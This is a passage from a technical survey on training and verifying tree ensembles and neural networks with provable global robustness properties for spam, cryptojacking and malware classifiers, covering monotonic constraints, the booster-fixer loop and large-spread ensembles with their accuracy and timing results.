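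This is enough because if two inputs that differ only in the constrained feature separate in a tree, they separate at a test of that feature. The input with the lower value then gets at most the midpoint, and the other gets at least the midpoint. A sum of such trees is also monotonic. The certificate is global and needs no solver.

A ReLU network is monotonic if none of its weights is negative, because ReLU and sums with nonnegative weights preserve order. For a feature that should lower the score, the designer multiplies the input by −1. The score of such a network is also convex, so it can rise more steeply as an input grows but can't level off after rising. For example, the network can't learn that ten links are more suspicious than one but 50 are no more suspicious than ten.

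An unconstrained monotonic neural network, or UMNN, avoids this limit. It uses a network to compute a slope that is never negative, then integrates the slope to get the score. Chen, Liao and colleagues tested a version that adds up several such functions with positive weights.

The table gives the share of spam caught, followed by the share of harmless inputs flagged.

| Model | Twitter spam accounts | Twitter spam links |
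|---|---|---|
| Ordinary XGBoost | 87.0% / 2.3% | 99.0% / 1.5% |
| Monotonic XGBoost | 86.7% / 2.7% | 99.4% / 1.7% |
| Ordinary network | 86.4% / 2.5% | 98.8% / 2.9% |
| UMNN | 86.0% / 3.9% | 98.8% / 2.6% |
| Network with nonnegative weights | 78.3% / 2.5% | 98.0% / 6.9% |
| Linear model with nonnegative weights | 70.1% / 2.4% | 93.2% / 18.6% |

For XGBoost, monotonicity costs very little. The network with nonnegative weights loses much more, perhaps partly because its score can't level off.

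Checking one split at a time doesn't work for most other properties. For example, whether a feature can move the total score by more than 8 depends on the combined output of all the trees.

### Turning trees into rules

Chen, Liao and colleagues handle these other properties by turning the trees into a logic ensemble and repairing that. Each leaf becomes a rule of the form

$$(\alpha_1x_{j_1}<\beta_1)\ \wedge\ \dots\ \wedge\ (\alpha_mx_{j_m}<\beta_m)\ \to\ R.$$

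If all the conditions hold, the rule adds R to the score. Training can adjust every α, β and R.

At first, exactly one rule from each tree applies to any input. Training then changes the rules separately, so they may stop forming a tree. Suppose a tree splits accounts at 0.285 on the share of their tweets that contain links. If training raises the limit to 0.3 only in the rule for accounts below the split, an account with a share of 0.29 satisfies both rules and receives both values. Training can also reverse a test by making its coefficient negative, since −0.5x < 2 means x is above −4. A logic ensemble can therefore represent more functions than a tree ensemble with the same number of rules.

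### The booster-fixer loop

Training alternates between a booster, which adds a tree to improve accuracy, and a fixer, which repairs the whole model:

1. XGBoost adds one tree, and the program rewrites it as rules.
2. The integer program for pairs of inputs searches for a violation of the property.
3. If it finds one, the program notes which rules apply to each input and writes a linear constraint on the values of those rules.
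4. The program smooths the rules and trains them for one pass through the data by projected gradient descent. This means that it follows each gradient step by moving to the nearest rule values that satisfy all the constraints so far.
5. The program makes the rules discrete again and returns to step 2. Once the solver proves that no violation exists, the booster adds the next tree.

Smoothing is necessary because a rule's output jumps at its thresholds, which leaves gradient descent with no direction in which to move them. The program replaces each test with a steep S-shaped curve from 0 to 1, and each "and" with a product. If the two conditions of a rule hold to degrees of 0.9 and 0.8, the rule contributes 72% of its value. To make the rules discrete again, the program drops the curves and keeps the trained numbers. Unlike randomized smoothing, this smoothing is used only in training. The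 solver checks the discrete rules, so errors in the smooth approximation can't invalidate the proof.

### One repair, step by step

Chen, Liao and colleagues illustrate the loop with a small cryptojacking detector. Its two features are whether a page uses WebAssembly (a format for running fast code in a browser) and how many web workers (background threads) the page starts. The score should never fall as the number of workers rises. One of the initial rules adds −1.99 to the score for pages with no WebAssembly and at most one worker.

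The solver finds a violation. A page with WebAssembly and one worker scores higher than the same page with three workers. A rule with value $R_1$ applies to the first page and a rule with value $R_2$ to the second, so the new constraint is

$$R_1\le R_2.$$

Suppose a gradient step would set $R_1$ to 1.5 and $R_2$ to 0.9. The projection instead sets both to 1.2, the nearest values that satisfy the constraint. The constraint covers every pair of pages to which these two rules apply, whatever their exact numbers of workers. In this example, the solver can prove monotonicity after one repair.

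The second example needs more repairs. Changing an account's share of tweets with links must not move its score by more than 1. The solver finds that for an account with 2,000 followers, changing the share from 0.9 to 0.223 moves the score by 1.31. The program adds the constraint $|R_3-R_1|\le1$ and retrains the classifier, but the solver then finds another violation.

The projection works only if the permitted scores form a convex set, meaning that the average of any two permitted pairs of scores is also permitted. Monotonicity and stability meet this condition, but the high-confidence property doesn't. With a confidence threshold of 98%, or a score of 3.89, that property permits a fall from 6 to 0 and a fall from 3 to −3, but forbids their average, a fall from 4.5 to −1.5. The fixer therefore trains for the stronger condition described earlier, which limits how far changes to low-cost features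 can lower the score.

### Why the loop can stop without success

Chen, Liao and colleagues state that the algorithm always stops but may not find a classifier. It stops because there are only finitely many constraints to add. With K rules, at most $2^K$ different sets of rules can apply to an input, so there are at most $4^K$ pairs of sets. Each constraint settles one pair permanently, even if thresholds change later. This bound is little help in estimating running time, since ten trees of depth 5 can produce 320 rules, which gives a bound of $4^{320}$ pairs.

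The algorithm fails if the constraints contradict each other. Suppose a designer requires a score of at least 1 for every account less than a week old, and at most −1 for every account with 10,000 followers. An account can meet both conditions, so no classifier satisfies both requirements.

For the five security properties in the experiments, the constraints can't contradict each other, because setting every rule value to zero satisfies all of them. But that classifier scores every input as zero and flags it as malicious. The practical risks with these properties are that training takes too long or that the resulting classifier has a valid proof but poor accuracy.

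### Helping the solver

Searching for violations takes most of the training time. The solver starts with a 30-second limit and gets more time if it finds neither a violation nor a proof. Chen, Liao and colleagues use several shortcuts to make the integer program smaller.

For monotonicity and stability, the fixer needs to repair only the newest tree, because a sum of monotonic trees is monotonic and stability limits add up. For example, ten trees with a limit of 0.8 each have a total limit of 8.

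For the high-confidence property, the first six trees on the Twitter tasks use no low-cost features, so they satisfy the property automatically. Only the last four trees can use every feature.

The account classifier with all five properties has six trees and a similar schedule. The first tree uses only features that have no monotonicity or low-cost requirement. The second and third leave out low-cost features, and the fourth and fifth leave out monotonic ones. Only the sixth can use all the features, and the fixer then enforces all five properties together.

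### What the properties cost in accuracy

The experiments used 4,000 web pages with seven features, 40,000 Twitter accounts with 15 features, and 422,672 links posted on Twitter with 25 features. Apart from the six-tree model above, each cryptojacking model had four trees of depth 4, and each Twitter model had ten trees of depth 5. Each cell in the table gives the share of malicious inputs caught and the share of harmless inputs flagged.

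| Property built in | Cryptojacking | Spam accounts | Spam links |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (XGBoost) | 100% / 0.3% | 87.0% / 2.3% | 99.0% / 1.5% |
| Monotonicity | 100% / 0.3% | 83.2% / 3.2% | 96.3% / 3.5% |
| Stability | 100% / 0.3% | 86.0% / 2.1% | 92.9% / 3.3% |
| High confidence | 100% / 0.3% | 86.1% / 2.6% | 97.6% / 5.4% |
| Redundancy | – | 85.5% / 3.2% | – |
| Small neighbourhood | 100% / 0.3% | 83.9% / 2.5% | 97.1% / 2.8% |
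| All of these | 100% / 3.2% | 81.6% / 2.4% | – |

With all five properties, the account classifier misses 18.4% of spam accounts instead of 13.0%, an increase of about two fifths, with almost no change in false alarms. That loss may be acceptable if spammers would otherwise learn to evade the filter. The ordinary model catches 87.0% of spam accounts, but that figure doesn't measure how many it would still catch after spammers adapt.

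For cryptojacking, enforcing each property alone does not worsen performance on this test set. Enforcing them all together raises false alarms from about two to about 19 of the roughly 600 harmless test pages. The combined model also has the strict stability limit of 0.1, so its high-confidence guarantee is again empty.

Training for these properties raises error rates most, in relative terms, on spam links. Each property at least doubles the share of spam missed and increases false alarms by a factor of nearly two or more. Chen, Liao and colleagues didn't train a combined model for this task, the largest of the three.

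Some of the loss in performance comes from the training method. Monotonic XGBoost catches 86.7% of spam accounts and 99.4% of spam links, while the monotonic logic ensembles catch 83.2% and 96.3%, with more false alarms on both tasks. The five-property account model ranks accounts better overall than the logic ensemble trained only for monotonicity. Chen, Liao and colleagues attribute this to the schedule of features. A better training method might therefore achieve the same guarantees with a smaller loss in performance.

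The median training time was 25 minutes for cryptojacking, 29 hours for spam accounts and three days for spam links, compared with about one minute for ordinary XGBoost. Three days may be too long for a platform that has to retrain its filter whenever spammers change tactics, although Chen, Liao and colleagues reasonably note that computing time is cheap.

### Networks trained on local versions

For most of these global properties, no one had previously trained a classifier, so Chen, Liao and colleagues compared their models with networks trained on local versions of the properties. They trained those networks with DL2, which turns a logical property into a penalty. During training, DL2 repeatedly starts from the training examples to search for inputs that violate the property, and penalizes the network for any violation it finds.

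For 11 of the 13 networks trained on a single property, an attack found a counterexample to the global version of that property. The attacks found none for the cryptojacking network trained for high confidence or the spam-account network trained for stability, but this doesn't prove that either network satisfies its property globally. The high-confidence attack also found no counterexample for the ordinary cryptojacking network, so the cryptojacking result doesn't show that DL2 helped.

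The comparison is uneven, because Chen, Liao and colleagues had no way to test the ordinary and DL2 networks except by attacking them, so even if one of these networks had a global property, it could at best count as unknown. The two kinds of monotonic network have a proof of monotonicity, but it comes from their design.

### Keeping thresholds far apart

The booster-fixer loop still has to solve an NP-hard problem at every repair. Calzavara, Cazzaro and colleagues (2023), in *Verifiable Learning for Robust Tree Ensembles*, instead train only ensembles that are easy to verify. In their "large-spread" ensembles, any two thresholds on the same feature in different trees must be more than 2k apart, where k is the largest change the attacker can make.

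An attacker can change a feature's value from x to anything between x − k and x + k. This window is 2k wide, so it can't contain thresholds from two different trees, although it may contain several from the same tree. Each feature can therefore help the attacker in at most one tree.

In their example, three trees test the same feature at thresholds of 10, 12 and 17, and an attacker can change that feature by up to 2. For an input at 11, lowering the value can change the first tree's prediction and raising it can change the second's, but no single value does both. A verifier that checked each tree separately would find two successful attacks and might wrongly report that the majority vote can change. The thresholds at 12 and 17 can't cause this problem, because no input is within 2 of both.

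In a large-spread ensemble, attacks on different trees use different features, so the attacker can combine them freely. The size of the combined attack is the sum of the separate sizes under L0 and L1, the square root of the sum of their squares under L2, and the largest separate size under L-infinity.

Under L0, the attacker can replace a feature with any value, so no distance between thresholds is enough. Each feature may therefore appear in only one tree.

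### Verifying one input

For a majority vote, the verifier finds the smallest change that makes each tree, taken separately, give the wrong answer. It sorts these changes and combines the smallest ones until a majority of the trees are wrong. Suppose five trees all vote "fraud", and the three smallest changes are 0.3, 0.4 and 0.5, each to a different feature. Together they measure 0.5 under L-infinity, 0.71 under L2 and 1.2 under L1, so an attack limited to 0.6 succeeds only under L-infinity. The check is exact and takes O(N + m log m) time for N nodes and m trees.

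Boosted trees are harder to certify because their votes have different weights. An attacker may have to choose between a small change to the input that barely lowers the score and a larger one that lowers it a lot. Calzavara, Lucchese and colleagues (2024), in *Verifiable Boosted Tree Ensembles*, give a separate method for each distance measure.

Under L-infinity, attacking one tree does not change the attacker's options for the others. The verifier takes the most damaging leaf the attacker can reach in each tree and adds up the score changes, in time proportional to the number of nodes.

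Under L0, the attacker has to divide a limited number of feature changes among the trees, as in the knapsack problem. Suppose a payment has a fraud score of 1.0. Changing one feature can lower tree A's output by 0.6, tree B's by 0.5 or tree C's by 0.3, and changing two can lower tree B's by 0.9. The verifier goes through the trees and records the largest total drop for each number of changes.

| Trees considered | One change | Two changes |
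|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| A and B | 0.6 | 1.1 |
| A, B and C | 0.6 | 1.1 |

The score stays at 0.4 or higher after any one change, so the payment has a certificate against one change. Two changes can lower the score to −0.1, so the payment has no certificate against two changes.

For L1 and L2, the verifier uses the same method after converting the distances to whole numbers. If it rounds the distances down and the attacker's budget up, it may report false alarms but never misses an attack. Calzavara and colleagues prove that exact verification of large-spread boosted ensembles remains NP-hard under L0, L1 and L2, but the knapsack method is fast because the budgets are small in practice.

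### Training with spaced thresholds

The 2023 method starts with an ordinary random forest several times larger than necessary and selects trees from it. Trees reuse the most informative features at nearly the same thresholds, so in the datasets tested any two trees broke the condition, and selection alone failed. The method therefore picks the tree with the fewest conflicts, pushes conflicting thresholds apart by random amounts, and discards the tree if conflicts remain. It can also divide the features into groups and train part of the ensemble on each group.

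The table shows the results for ensembles of 101 trees with a maximum depth of 6. Robustness is the share of test inputs that the ensemble classifies correctly and that no L-infinity attack within the budget can make it misclassify. A range means that the verifier for ordinary forests ran out of time on some inputs.

| Dataset and budget | Accuracy, ordinary | Accuracy, spaced | Robustness, ordinary | Robustness, spaced |
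|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 2 or 6; 0.015 | 99% | 99% | 62–72% | 94% |
| Fashion-MNIST, two classes; 0.015 | 96% | 92% | 50–52% | 89% |
| REWEMA (malware); 0.015 | 98% | 88% | 78% | 88% |
| Webspam; 0.0006 | 94% | 85% | 81% | 82% |

The method works well on the images but poorly on the two security datasets. On REWEMA, the error rate rises from 2% to 12%. On Webspam, accuracy falls by nine points for a one-point gain in robustness.

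The boosted version performs much better. It extends LightGBM, a widely used boosting program, so that once a tree uses a threshold, later trees can't use nearby thresholds on the same feature. Later trees can still correct earlier trees' errors by using other features. In the 2024 experiments, accuracy matched ordinary boosting to the nearest percentage point under L-infinity and was at most three points lower under L0 and L1.

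The published version of *Verifiable Boosted Tree Ensembles*, by Calzavara, Cazzaro and colleagues, compares boosting with the older training method. On Webspam with a budget of 0.0006, boosting raises accuracy from 85% to 97% and robustness from 82% to 96%. Most of the earlier loss therefore came from the older training method rather than from the spacing.

Verification is also much faster in most of these comparisons. On the MNIST test set, the 2023 verifier took 129 seconds for a large-spread ensemble of 101 trees. Silva, the exact verifier described earlier, took 14,448 seconds for an ordinary forest of the same size and left 190 images undecided. For boosted ensembles of equal size and 500 test inputs, the 2023 verifier took 4 seconds on Fashion-MNIST at a budget of 0.015, while Silva took 3,448. On MNIST at a budget of 0.01, however, Silva took only 1 second and the 2023 verifier took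 13.

### From single inputs to all inputs

Calzavara and colleagues publish only single-input certificates for large-spread ensembles and leave global robustness to future work. They test three of the global security properties in local form, by fixing one input of the pair to a test example. Their boosted models satisfy stability, the limit on score decreases and the small-neighbourhood property at every test input in both Twitter tasks. Accuracy is at most two points below that of ordinary boosting, and checking a whole test set takes at most 12 seconds. These results are encouraging, but finding no violations at 63,401 test links doesn't prove that none exist elsewhere.

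Global questions can still be hard when thresholds are widely spaced. Deciding whether any input gets a positive score remains NP-hard because the earlier proof by Ahmad and colleagues, which turns each clause of a 3-SAT problem into a tree, still works. For each feature, the thresholds that stand for "false" go below those that stand for "true", and the trees test for values below the first kind and above the second, so no value can count as both true and false. Fixing the input removes this difficulty because it determines which leaf the input reaches in every tree.

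Some global guarantees follow from the spacing. If an attacker changes r features by at most 2k each, at most r trees can change their output, whatever the starting input. With a majority vote, the attacker therefore can't change the prediction on any input where the winning class leads by more than 2r votes. The same reasoning applies to Hammoudeh and Lowd's method, which trains models on separate groups of features. For boosted trees, the score can't change by more than the sum of the r largest ranges of leaf values.

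If a feature appears in only one tree, its exact stability limit is also easy to compute, even when the attacker can replace it with any value. The verifier compares every pair of leaves in that tree that two inputs differing only in this feature can reach, and takes the largest difference in value. This could prove the global stability property without a solver, although the published experiments don't report such a test.

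The L-infinity verifier is also fast enough, at about 8 milliseconds per input on Fashion-MNIST, for the earlier rule of checking each input as it arrives and abstaining if the check fails. This rule gives a global guarantee for pairs.

### How certified training of networks differs

Most certified training methods for neural networks are also local. A typical method draws a box around each training example, passes the box through the layers to bound the network's scores, and penalizes the worst score the bounds allow. Training can lower this penalty by moving the decision boundary away from the example or by choosing weights that make the bounds tighter.

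Some network designs guarantee a global property whatever weights training produces. The monotonic networks above do this, as do the networks by Leino and colleagues, which abstain when the top class's lead is too small for the slope bound. Training can make these networks inaccurate or too quick to abstain, but it can't break the guarantee. Monotonic splits in XGBoost work the same way.

A logic ensemble is guaranteed to have its property only once the solver has proved it. A similar loop for networks would need a solver that, after every repair, either proves a global property or finds a counterexample. The verifier by Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen often still has a gap between its bounds after three hours on one question. Chen, Liao and colleagues describe an alternative called ART, which penalizes possible violations so that a penalty of zero would amount to a proof. They report that the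 penalty never reached zero in ART's own experiments.

Xiao and colleagues' ReLU penalty is a neural-network counterpart to large-spread training. It speeds up exact verification but doesn't improve the worst case, whereas spaced thresholds reduce the worst case under L-infinity from exponential to linear time. Calzavara and colleagues plan to look for restrictions on networks that would have a similar effect.
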